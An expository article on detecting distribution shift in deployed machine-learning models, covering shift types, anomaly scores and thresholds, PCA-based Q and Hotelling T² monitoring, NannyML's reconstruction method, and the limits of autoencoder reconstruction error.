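# Dimensionality reduction and anomaly detection for spotting distribution shift in deployed models

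## What a monitor of model inputs tries to detect

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in deployment. It is a common cause of failure in machine learning, because good test results only show that a model works on data like the test data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from vehicles and robots: a camera starts to produce blurred images, fog is thicker than the designers expected, or a vision model trained only on daytime images runs at night.

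An input monitor is a program that runs alongside the model and checks incoming data for distribution shift. It gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input resembles a reference set of normal data. Dimensionality reduction methods, such as principal component analysis and autoencoders, compress an input to a few numbers, and the score can be based on how much information this loses. The local outlier factor, an anomaly detection method, compares the density of reference data around an input with the density around its neighbours.

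### Why watch the inputs

Conventional software often raises an error when it receives data of the wrong type, but a neural network that classifies chest X-rays returns a diagnosis for any image of the right size, including a photograph of a cat. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton write in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently".

The direct way to catch a failure is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, called labels. In deployment, labels often come late or never. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) points out that a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months to settle, and that paying people to label images can cost too much. Software can extract labels from radiologists' reports, but a shift may corrupt those labels too. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures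 in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that there may be no labels at all when a model predicts events far in the future.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how late labels delay an alarm. The simulated classifier received 300 cases a day while the data drifted in steps of about 1.7 days. An alarm went off once labels showed that precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, had dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it came several steps later. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, no alarm came within the simulated period.

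Inputs are available as soon as the model runs. Few medical products seem to be monitored systematically, whether through inputs or other data. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

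### Kinds of shift

Write P for the distribution of the training data and Q for that of the deployment data. Each example is a pair of an input x and its correct answer y. For a chest X-ray classifier, x is the image and y might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely pneumonia is given the image. P(y) is how common pneumonia is, and P(x | y) describes what the images of patients with or without pneumonia look like.

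In covariate shift, the inputs change, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). The standard medical example is a new scanner, which produces brighter or sharper images without changing the correct diagnosis. Another example is a change in the mix of patients, such as a higher share of women. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) simulated both with PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays from two scanners, by varying the share of images from one scanner and the share of female patients.

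In label shift, the proportions of the correct answers change, Q(y) ≠ P(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, Q(x | y) = P(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Real proportions can change this much. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* followed a COVID-19 classifier in 12 US hospitals. In one week of November 2020, 20.4% of the X-rays came from patients with confirmed COVID-19, compared with 4.8% between January and March 2021. The later figure covered only X-rays that had triggered the decision-support tool, so selection may explain part of the fall.

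Label shift usually changes the other factors too. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of patients without it. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 5.1% of images show the shadow, and a patient with the shadow has a 1.6% chance of pneumonia. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, about 8.8% of images show the shadow, and that chance rises to 46%. Q(x) and Q(y | x) have both changed, even though pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before.

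Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer, Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). Dolin and colleagues name new medical guidelines and shifts in clinical practice among its causes. If radiologists agree to count a fainter shadow as pneumonia, the correct answer changes for some images even though the images stay the same. Dolin and colleagues reserve the term "concept drift" for the pure case, in which the distribution of inputs does not change. Usage varies, and *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) applies the term to any change in the data over time. It reports the names "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs and "real drift" for a change in Q(y | x).

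A new disease does not fit neatly into any of these categories. When COVID-19 reached the Ontario hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, cloudy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon on X-rays, became much more frequent, and patients with other illnesses came less often. Both the inputs and the proportions of familiar diagnoses changed. A classifier whose list of diagnoses predates the disease also cannot output the correct diagnosis, and Kore and colleagues warn that it may report a new pathology as normal.

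It is hard to tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift has occurred. The January jump in reported pneumonia could come from an outbreak, or from a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy. Lipton and colleagues state that detecting, measuring and correcting the shift is impossible without assumptions about what P and Q have in common. Roschewitz and colleagues observe that a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is. The right remedy depends on the kind of shift, because recalibrating the outputs can fix label shift but may make matters worse if the scanner caused the jump.

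### One strange input, or a changed stream

A monitor can test whether a single input is unlike the reference set or whether the whole stream of inputs has changed. Either can be true without the other.

Suppose a technician uploads a knee X-ray to the chest classifier. The knee is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it does not come from the distribution of the reference set, and any diagnosis for it is worthless. But one knee among ten thousand ordinary chests barely changes the stream as a whole. In the pneumonia outbreak, the share of images with the shadow rises from 5.1% to 8.8%, yet each of those images resembles images already in the reference set. A monitor therefore can't detect the outbreak by inspecting any single X-ray and has to measure how many X-rays show the shadow.

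*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats problems like the knee example as a hypothesis test of whether a single input x came from P or from some other distribution. In the outbreak example, the monitor tests a window of consecutive inputs together. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a window of k inputs from Q to test whether Q differs from P, and looks for the smallest k that suffices. Rabanser and colleagues note that shift detection reduces to anomaly detection when there is only one input. They also concede that their own method, which compares whole sets of data with a two-sample test, cannot decide whether any given input is out-of-distribution.

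The choice between judging single inputs and comparing windows of inputs affects how soon a monitor can raise an alarm. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), most of the tools that judge single images took a few milliseconds or less per image, while the tools that compare windows had to wait for enough images to accumulate. The wait can be short when the change is drastic, but subtler changes need larger windows. *Combine and Conquer* (2024), which pools single-input scores over a window, could perfectly separate fully corrupted windows from normal ones with as few as 8 inputs.

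### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An anomaly score is a function s(x) that turns an input into one number. The operator picks a threshold t, and the monitor flags every input with s(x) > t. A common choice for t is the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out reference data, meaning normal data not used to fit the monitor. The false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags, is then about 5%. A clinic that takes 300 X-rays a day would get about 15 flags a day even if its data had not shifted. Raising t reduces false alarms but lets more anomalies through.

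The operator sets t on held-out data because a compression method reproduces the data it learned from better than fresh data from the same source. If the operator set t on the learning data, t would be too low, and normal inputs would exceed it more than 5% of the time. For tests of whole streams, Seldon's *Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the Alibi Detect software library, similarly advises fitting the compression on one portion of the normal data and comparing new inputs with another portion.

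To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. If four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three anomalous inputs score 3.5, 5 and 6, the anomalous input scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one normal and one anomalous input, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A score that ranks inputs at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

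A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold needed in practice. The false-positive rate at 95% detection measures false alarms at a specific threshold. It is the share of normal inputs the monitor flags when the threshold is set to flag 95% of anomalous inputs, so lower is better. Some papers swap the roles and report the share of anomalous inputs that pass when 95% of normal inputs pass. Both AUROC and the false-positive rate require a collection of known anomalies, which a monitor in use does not have. The results therefore depend on which anomalies the researchers chose. For example, a score that separates knee images from chest images with a near-perfect AUROC may do poorly at separating images from two makes of scanner.

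### Why monitors compress the inputs

A small greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 40,000 numbers. According to Seldon, running a statistical test directly on such a list is often computationally infeasible or unsuitable, and distances between inputs reflect similarity better after compression. Rabanser and colleagues add that standard tests for comparing two sets of data become less able to detect differences as the number of dimensions grows. In their experiments on small colour photographs, they compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to 32, which preserved roughly 80% of the variance when they used principal component analysis. Kore and colleagues compressed each X-ray to 512 numbers.

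A monitor can measure what the compression loses, or it can compare the compressed coordinates with those of the reference set. In most adults, height and arm span are nearly equal, so a single number, their average, describes both quite well. A height of 172 cm and an arm span of 168 cm compress to 170. Rebuilding the pair from that number gives 170 and 170. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original pair and the rebuilt one, which here is 2² + 2² = 8.

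A person 180 cm tall with an arm span of 140 cm has an ordinary compressed value, 160, but a reconstruction error of 20² + 20² = 800. A person whose height and arm span are both 230 cm has a reconstruction error of zero but a compressed value far outside the usual range. A monitor that used only one of the two signals would miss one of these people.

Comparing coordinates can also miss some shifts. Many different inputs compress to the same values, so it is easy to construct a shift that changes the inputs but not the distribution of the compressed coordinates. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but guess that such shifts are very rare unless somebody produces them on purpose, and they do not offer their method as a defence against attackers.

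### Why pure concept drift is invisible

A monitor that sees only inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Every anomaly score s(x) depends only on x, so if the distribution of x stays the same, so does the distribution of s(x) and of any statistic computed over a window of scores. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate still flags 5% of inputs after the drift. Monitoring the model's predictions does not help either, because a fixed model's prediction is also a function of x. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state the same limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, writing that without labels, only drift that changes the inputs is detectable, whether or not their relation to the correct answer also changes.

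*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* gives an example in which a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 as the simulated drift grew, yet none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. Tests on the features that mattered most for the prediction all returned p-values well above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The simulation shows that such a failure can occur but does not measure how often it does.

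Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for a change in the data and for a drop in the model's performance, and the performance test needs labels. Kore and colleagues suggest saving money by paying for labels when an input monitor raises an alarm. This works for shifts that alter the inputs, but a new guideline could make a hospital's classifier wrong without changing the images. A hospital that labelled images only after an alarm would have no way to discover this, so some labelling has to continue when there is no alarm.

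## Principal component analysis: distance from the usual pattern and distance along it

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many related measurements with a few numbers, as the average did for height and arm span. Each number combines the measurements along one of the directions in which the reference data vary most. A monitor can then give each new input two anomaly scores. One is the input's distance from the usual pattern, and the other is its distance from the centre along that pattern.

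### How PCA compresses and rebuilds an input

Each input is a list of d variables, such as pixel values, sensor readings or numbers from an inner layer of a neural network. The procedure has five steps:

1. Centre and scale. Subtract each variable's mean over the reference set and divide by its standard deviation, so that every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Call the resulting list z.
2. Find the directions of greatest variance. The first principal component is the direction along which the reference data vary most. Each further component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. Mathematically, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue λ.
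3. Keep the first k directions, and write them as the columns of a matrix P.
4. Project. Compute the k coordinates t = Pᵀz, which are the compressed version of the input.
5. Rebuild. Compute ẑ = Pt, which has d variables again.

The monitor carries out the first three steps once, on the reference set. It then applies the same means, standard deviations and directions to every new input, and computes

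Q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + (z_d − ẑ_d)²

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_k²/λ_k

Q is the reconstruction error, which engineers also call the squared prediction error. Its average over the reference set is the sum of the eigenvalues of the discarded directions. T² is Hotelling's T-squared, which divides each squared coordinate by the usual variance in that direction, so its average over the reference set is k.

### A worked example with two variables

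For two standardised variables with a correlation of 0.9, PCA finds the directions (1, 1), with variance 1.9, and (1, −1), with variance 0.1. The first accounts for 95% of the total variance, so we set k = 1. Rebuilding an input then replaces both variables with their average.

| Input | Rebuilt as | Q (average 0.1) | T² (average 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.05 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
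| (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 0 | 105 |

Each value in the input (1, −1) is ordinary on its own, because about a third of normally distributed values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. The combination is very unusual because the two variables nearly always move together. Its Q is 1² + 1² = 2, twenty times the average. If the data are normally distributed, only about 1 in 130,000 inputs has a Q this large.

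The input (10, 10) is ten standard deviations from the mean in both variables, but the two values are equal, so their average reproduces both exactly and Q is 0. Its coordinate along the diagonal is 20/√2, or about 14.1, which gives T² = 200/1.9 ≈ 105.

The same thing happens with any number of variables. Every point in the subspace spanned by the kept directions has the form Pc for some coordinates c. Projecting it gives PᵀPc = c, because the columns of P have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Rebuilding gives back Pc, so the residual is zero however large c is. Moving any input parallel to the subspace also leaves its Q unchanged, so (1001, 999) has the same Q as (1, −1). *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2023) shows a change in a data stream that its PCA version cannot detect for this reason.

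T² has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure movement at right angles to the subspace. *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes Q as the usual default because it directly tests whether an input has left the subspace. T² is useful when anomalies are likely to stay inside the subspace, for example when an input has a large coordinate in a kept direction that normally varies little.

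### Control charts in chemical plants

Engineers developed these scores to monitor factories. A chemical plant may record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates every second, but MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, point out that only a few underlying events drive the process at any time. They show that charting each measurement separately can miss a bad lot, using an example of two product quality measurements with a correlation of −0.94. One lot stays within the 99% limits on both charts, yet the customer complains about it. Plotting the two measurements against each other shows that the lot is clearly outside the normal range of combinations.

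MacGregor and Kourti recommend a T² chart for the main directions and a Q chart for the rest, rather than a single T² chart for all d directions. The last directions have tiny variances and, they say, generally represent random noise. T² divides by those variances, so including these directions would let slight deviations trigger alarms. The Q chart detects events of a kind absent from the reference data, which push measurements off the subspace.

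Both charts need an upper limit. For T², MacGregor and Kourti give a formula for n normally distributed reference inputs. With k kept directions it becomes

T²_lim = k(n − 1)(n + 1) / (n(n − k)) · F(k, n − k)

where F is the chosen percentile of the F-distribution, a standard distribution for ratios of variances. With one direction and 20 reference inputs, the 99% limit is about 8.6. It falls towards 6.6 as the reference set grows and the estimates become more certain.

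For Q, the standard limit comes from *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979), in which Jackson and Mudholkar proposed tests for the residuals of a single observation and of a group. They assumed that the covariance matrix is known. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the sums of the discarded eigenvalues, of their squares and of their cubes, and let h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²). The limit is

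Q_lim = θ₁ · [1 + c·h·√(2θ₂)/θ₁ + θ₂h(h − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h)

where c is the chosen percentile of the standard normal distribution, 2.33 for a 99% limit. In the worked example the only discarded eigenvalue is 0.1, so θ₁ = 0.1, θ₂ = 0.01, θ₃ = 0.001 and h = 1/3. The limit comes to about 0.66, and the input (1, −1) exceeds it three times over.

These formulas can set the limit too low, because PCA fits the reference data better than new data. Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC*, report that industrial users needed a 99.9% limit for Q to avoid too many false alarms. A factory may have only a few dozen normal production runs, too few to hold many back. To correct the limit, Westerhuis and colleagues leave out one run at a time, fit the model on the others and compute Q for the run left out. A 99% limit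 based on these values is sufficient.

Current research still uses PCA monitors. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents operate a chemical plant, fits PCA to 3,040 simulated samples of 42 variables, taken half a minute apart. The variables include the outputs of the plant's automatic controllers, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it from the other measurements. The threshold for each score is the larger of the theoretical 99% limit and the 99th percentile of the training data. The monitor confirms a fault when at least one score exceeds its threshold for three samples in a row.

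If samples were independent, a score with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a one-in-a-million chance of falsely exceeding its threshold three times in a row. But samples taken half a minute apart are rarely independent, so one false alarm makes the next more likely. *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components* notes that traditional control charts assume independence over time and that this assumption is increasingly unrealistic. The same problem affects a model that receives consecutive frames of a video.

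### NannyML's version for deployed models

NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection* describes how this open-source library for monitoring deployed models applies PCA to tables of model inputs such as loan applications. The software fills in missing values, replaces each category with its frequency, and standardises every variable. It then fits PCA on the reference set, by default keeping enough directions to capture 65% of the variance. For each window of inputs, which NannyML calls a chunk, it averages the distance between each input and its rebuilt version. This distance is the square root of Q.

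This average means little by itself, because compression always loses something. NannyML computes it for many chunks of the reference set and raises an alert when a new chunk's average is more than three standard deviations from their mean. NannyML's *Data Reconstruction with PCA* gives an example using synthetic car-loan data with seven variables and 5,000 inputs per chunk. The normal band runs from 1.115 to 1.153. The first five chunks after the reference period stay inside it, and the next five rise to between 1.228 and 1.260.

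The method can detect shifts that no test of a single variable can. NannyML's "butterfly" data contain two strongly correlated variables, and the shift turns their correlation from positive to negative while each variable's distribution stays the same. In the worked example, changing the correlation from 0.9 to −0.9 would raise the average Q from 0.1 to 1.9.

NannyML states three assumptions or limitations in a blog post. One is that the data must have no gaps, since PCA cannot handle missing values. Filling gaps with a variable's mean is the simplest remedy, but it reduces the variance and weakens the correlations that PCA relies on.

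The reconstruction error must also stay stable as long as the data do not shift, which is hard to achieve with seasonal data. The post demonstrates the method on weather records, with September as the reference period. The first days of October show no shift, but the rest of the month shows a strong one. The change is real, but an operator who used one month as the reference set would get an alarm every autumn. A reference set that covers a whole year would include the seasons but widen the range of normal values.

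The last limitation, and the most important according to the post, is that the method misses non-linear shifts that preserve each variable's mean and standard deviation and the correlations between variables. The average of Q over a window equals the variance of the new data plus their squared mean along each discarded direction, summed over those directions. The variables' means, standard deviations and correlations determine both terms, so a shift that preserves these statistics cannot change the average of Q. The average of the unsquared distances can change slightly, but not necessarily enough to be detected. NannyML tested the method on the Datasaurus data, a collection of point clouds, one shaped like a dinosaur, that have nearly identical summary statistics. The error stayed within the normal band.

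NannyML's method also has no counterpart to T², so it has the same problem with inputs like (10, 10). If inflation raised salaries, car prices and down payments in their usual proportions, new loan applications could lie further along the kept directions without any increase in reconstruction error. Tests of individual variables, which NannyML also offers, would easily catch this shift. Another remedy is a detector such as PCA-CD, in the Menelaus library, which checks whether the distribution of the data along the principal components has changed.

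### Curved and clustered data

PCA describes the reference data with a flat subspace, which is a poor fit for data that lie on a curve. Programmers often encode the hour of the day as a point on a circle, so that 23:00 and 01:00 are close together. The reference data then form a ring with nothing in the middle. If a fault sends (0, 0) instead of a valid hour, the input lies at the mean of the reference set. Q and T² are then both zero for any k, although no reference input is nearby.

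Kernel PCA addresses this by first applying a non-linear transformation to the variables, which can straighten out a curve, and then following the same steps. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) uses kernel PCA at Ford to monitor vehicle transmissions with data from tests at the end of the production line, and computes T² from the compressed coordinates. Autoencoders, the subject of the next section, replace the flat subspace with a curved one that a neural network learns.

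PCA can also miss drift when the data form several clusters. In *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023) simulated 1,000 points from ten clusters placed at random in a 10-by-10 square. In one scenario all the clusters drifted by 2 units in both dimensions, and in another their standard deviations grew by 50% midway through. They repeated each scenario 50 times and tested the reconstruction error from one principal component. The p-values did not clearly separate the drifting data from shuffled copies, whereas those from their own nearest-neighbour test did.

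This comparison puts PCA at a disadvantage because ten clusters scattered over a square have no dominant direction. A single line summarizes them poorly, so even normal points have large residuals. Practical data sets usually have more variables and stronger correlations. The comparison does show that PCA needs correlated variables to work well, and an operator can check for those correlations before relying on PCA.

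### How many directions to keep

The choice of k determines which score responds to an anomaly. If we keep both directions in the worked example, the input (1, −1) has Q = 0 and T² = 20. A monitor that uses both scores would still flag it, but one that uses only reconstruction error would miss it.

NannyML's default can lead to this outcome when correlations are weak. With two standardised variables and a positive correlation r, the first direction captures a share (1 + r)/2 of the variance. If r is below 0.3, this share is less than the 65% that the default requires, so PCA keeps both directions and the reconstruction error is zero for every input. With more variables, PCA usually drops some directions, but an anomaly along any direction it keeps still doesn't add to the reconstruction error.

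A small k also has a drawback, because the discarded directions then include much ordinary variation, which raises the normal level of Q and makes a given deviation harder to notice. MacGregor and Kourti consider cross-validation perhaps the most reliable way to choose k, and they find that two or three directions often suffice for measurements of product quality. Cross-validation fits PCA on part of the reference set and checks how well different numbers of directions describe the rest. It therefore finds the k that describes normal data best, which may not be the k that best reveals a future shift.

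### Scaling and variables with little variance

PCA depends on the units of measurement. In NannyML's car-loan data, car values are in the tens of thousands of euros, while the ratio of debt to income is around 0.7. Without scaling, the monetary variables would determine almost all the directions and almost all of Q, so even a doubling of the debt ratio would be barely noticeable. Standardising gives every variable equal weight, including those that contain only noise. For quality control, MacGregor and Kourti usually prefer to scale each variable by the tolerance in its specification or by some other measure of its importance.

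Standardising the inputs does not make the residuals equal, because PCA describes some variables better than others. Suppose PCA discards two directions, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01, and the inputs shift by 0.5 along the second. The shift is five standard deviations, yet it raises the average Q only from 1.01 to 1.26. That rise is too small to distinguish from normal variation in a single input, though an average over thousands of inputs would reveal it. PCA selects directions by their variance, not by how much the model uses them, so the model may well depend on the second direction.

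Westerhuis and colleagues found the same problem in simulated data from a rubber plant. They fitted PARAFAC, a relative of PCA, to 48 normal production runs, with nine variables measured at 200 time points. A residual of 0.02 was common for the temperatures but rare for the density of the latex, yet ordinary Q weights both equally. A run contaminated with impurities from the start had a Q well below the 95% limit. When they divided each residual by the usual standard deviation for that variable and time, the same run exceeded the limit. One of the 48 normal runs was also just above it, which is no more than expected with a 95% limit.

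*MaRS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical images. Over 90% of the residuals' variance lay in fewer than a third of their directions. The paper compares tissue images from the MIDOG collection with out-of-distribution images from another collection, FNAC2019. Relative to normal images, the out-of-distribution images deviated 1.64 times as much in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. A score that accounted for these differences in variance outperformed the plain squared residual.

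These results and MacGregor and Kourti's warning about dividing by tiny variances can both be right, though they seem to conflict. When a small variance reflects a stable relation between variables, a deviation from that relation is informative. But with few reference inputs relative to the number of variables, some estimated variances will be far too small by chance, and a scaled score will raise false alarms on new normal data. An operator can check for this problem by comparing the false-alarm rates of the scaled and unscaled scores on held-out data.

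### Shifts that lower the reconstruction error

A shift can also make the inputs easier to compress. If the correlation in the worked example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the variance in the discarded direction drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the average Q falls by a factor of ten. A monitor with only an upper limit on Q would miss this shift.

NannyML raises an alert when the error crosses either the upper or the lower threshold. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, the documentation for a commercial statistics package, likewise gives a lower control limit for Q. A lower limit is of little use for a single input, because many normal inputs lie close to the subspace. In the worked example, Q is below 0.01 for about a quarter of normal inputs. The average over a window varies much less and can reveal an unusual number of small residuals.

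Missing data can cause such a fall. If every variable in a record is missing and the software fills each gap with the mean, the rebuilt record matches the filled one exactly, so its error is zero. In the car-loan example, the middle of the normal band is 1.134. If 2% of the records in a chunk had zero error, the average would drop to about 1.111, just below the lower limit of 1.115. But if the other records' errors also rose by 2%, the average would stay within the band and NannyML would not raise an alert.

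## Autoencoders: reconstruction error and when it misleads

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. A monitor can use the reconstruction error as an anomaly score, as it can with PCA. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can also describe reference data that lie along a curve. The score is only useful if the network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs worse than familiar ones. Experiments on handwritten digits, medical images and particle collisions show that this does not always happen.

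### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

The encoder g turns an input x of d variables into k numbers, t = g(x), which are the input's coordinates in latent space. The decoder h turns these numbers back into d variables, x̂ = h(t). The layer that holds the k numbers is called the bottleneck. For a small image, d might be 784 and k might be 16.

Training adjusts the weights of both parts to reduce the average reconstruction error over the n inputs of the reference set:

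loss = (1/n) · Σ ‖xᵢ − h(g(xᵢ))‖²

Training an autoencoder needs no labels, because each input serves as its own target. The weights then stay fixed, and the monitor scores each new input x by its reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖², where g is the encoder and h is the decoder. Some papers divide the score by the input dimension d, which does not change how it ranks inputs.

If every layer is linear, a network trained to minimise the average squared residual reconstructs data the same way as PCA. Its output lies in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions, and PCA's first k directions span the subspace with the smallest average squared residual. For centred data, PCA computes the coordinates Pᵀx, while the linear encoder may learn t = APᵀx, where A is any invertible k-by-k matrix. The best decoder then computes x̂ = PA⁻¹t, so A cancels and the output is PPᵀx, as in PCA. For example,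 with two correlated variables and k = 1, the encoder might output their sum and the decoder halve it, or the encoder might output their average and the decoder copy it. Both networks reconstruct each variable as the average.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) presents this result, which dates from the late 1980s, and shows that a linear autoencoder, like PCA, misses inputs that are far from the training data but inside the subspace.

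Practical autoencoders apply a non-linear function after most layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. These functions allow the decoder's outputs to form a curved surface. For example, when the hours of the day are encoded as points on a circle of radius 1, PCA gives the faulty input (0, 0) a reconstruction error of zero, but an autoencoder that had learned to output only points on the circle would rebuild it with an error of 1.

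A variational autoencoder adds randomness at the bottleneck. For each latent coordinate, the encoder outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. The training loss includes a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as these distributions depart from a standard normal. Decoding draws from a standard normal then produces new examples that resemble the training data. The model also gives an approximate likelihood for each input, which a monitor can use as a score instead of reconstruction error.

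### The argument for reconstruction error

The usual case for the score runs as follows:

1. The network learns to rebuild normal inputs accurately.
2. The bottleneck stops it from copying every possible input.
3. Therefore, it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly.

An autoencoder may reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well, even if it cannot copy every input. Training minimizes the error only on reference inputs, so it does not directly constrain the error on other inputs. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) call the network's behaviour on anomalies unpredictable. They expect it to reconstruct an anomaly well if the anomaly shares parts with normal data, such as local edges in an image, or if the decoder is too powerful.

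### How well the network rebuilds normal inputs

Training directly reduces the error on normal inputs, so their average error is usually low. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) reports the expected order on chest X-rays from the RSNA collection, with the lowest errors on normal training images, higher errors on normal test images, and the highest on abnormal test images.

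An average can hide a large overlap, however. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder with 16 latent coordinates on only the zeros from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They show several images of other digits that the network rebuilt with less error than at least 48% of the test zeros. Any threshold low enough to flag those images would also flag about half of all zeros.

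Better reconstruction of normal data can make detection worse. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The normal jets came from events that produce top quarks, and each was described by eight measurements. The anomalies were "semivisible" jets, which would contain invisible dark-matter particles if certain theories are right. As training went on, the AUROC rose and then fell to about 0.5. It was near 0.5 when the reconstruction error on normal jets reached its minimum, the point where an operator without anomalies to test on would normally stop training.

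### Whether a small bottleneck solves the problem

An autoencoder whose bottleneck is as large as the input could learn to copy everything, which would make its reconstruction error useless for detecting anomalies. Denouden and colleagues tested bottlenecks of 2 to 798 numbers on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. They trained each network on a single digit and treated the other nine as anomalies. The table gives the AUROC of the reconstruction error for three of the digits.

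| Bottleneck size | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 32 | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.738 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.999 | 0.715 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.998 | 0.691 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

A large bottleneck hurt detection considerably for the digit 2 and hardly at all for the digit 1. Even with a bottleneck of 798 numbers, the networks had not learned to copy everything, since every AUROC would then be close to 0.5. Cai and colleagues similarly found that, on chest X-rays, enlarging the bottleneck beyond 512 numbers did not reduce the errors further, and abnormal images still had larger errors than normal ones. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity.

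Cai and colleagues argue that a sufficiently small bottleneck prevents the network from learning to copy its input. Bouman and Heskes respond that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies even when the bottleneck holds only two numbers. In line with this, the CMS Collaboration found that shrinking its autoencoder's bottleneck from six numbers to five, four, three or two did not improve detection.

These findings are compatible because they concern different failures. A small bottleneck prevents the autoencoder from copying every input. With two latent coordinates, for example, the decoder can produce only a two-dimensional surface of outputs, so it cannot rebuild most conceivable inputs exactly. But that surface can extend far beyond the normal data or pass through gaps between groups of normal inputs, and any anomaly close to it may have a small reconstruction error.

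A good size is also hard to choose in advance. For reconstruction error alone, the best size in Denouden and colleagues' tests ranged from 2 for the digit 5 to 16 for the digit 4. They could identify these sizes only by comparing results on known anomalies.

### Experiments in two dimensions

Bouman and Heskes used two-dimensional data to map reconstruction error at every point around the reference set. They drew 100 points from one bell-shaped cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, or 100 from the curve x₂ = x₁² with added noise. Their autoencoders compressed the two variables to one number and had five units in each of the other hidden layers. For the curve, they also trained a deeper network with layers of 100 and 20 units. They called a reconstruction nearly perfect if its mean squared error was below 0.1.

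With ReLU units and a single cluster, the autoencoder reconstructed points almost perfectly in a region that extended well beyond the data. The error there was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder matched less well, but the errors were still too low to detect anomalies safely. On the curved data, the regions where anomalies would look normal were even larger, and the deeper network had them too.

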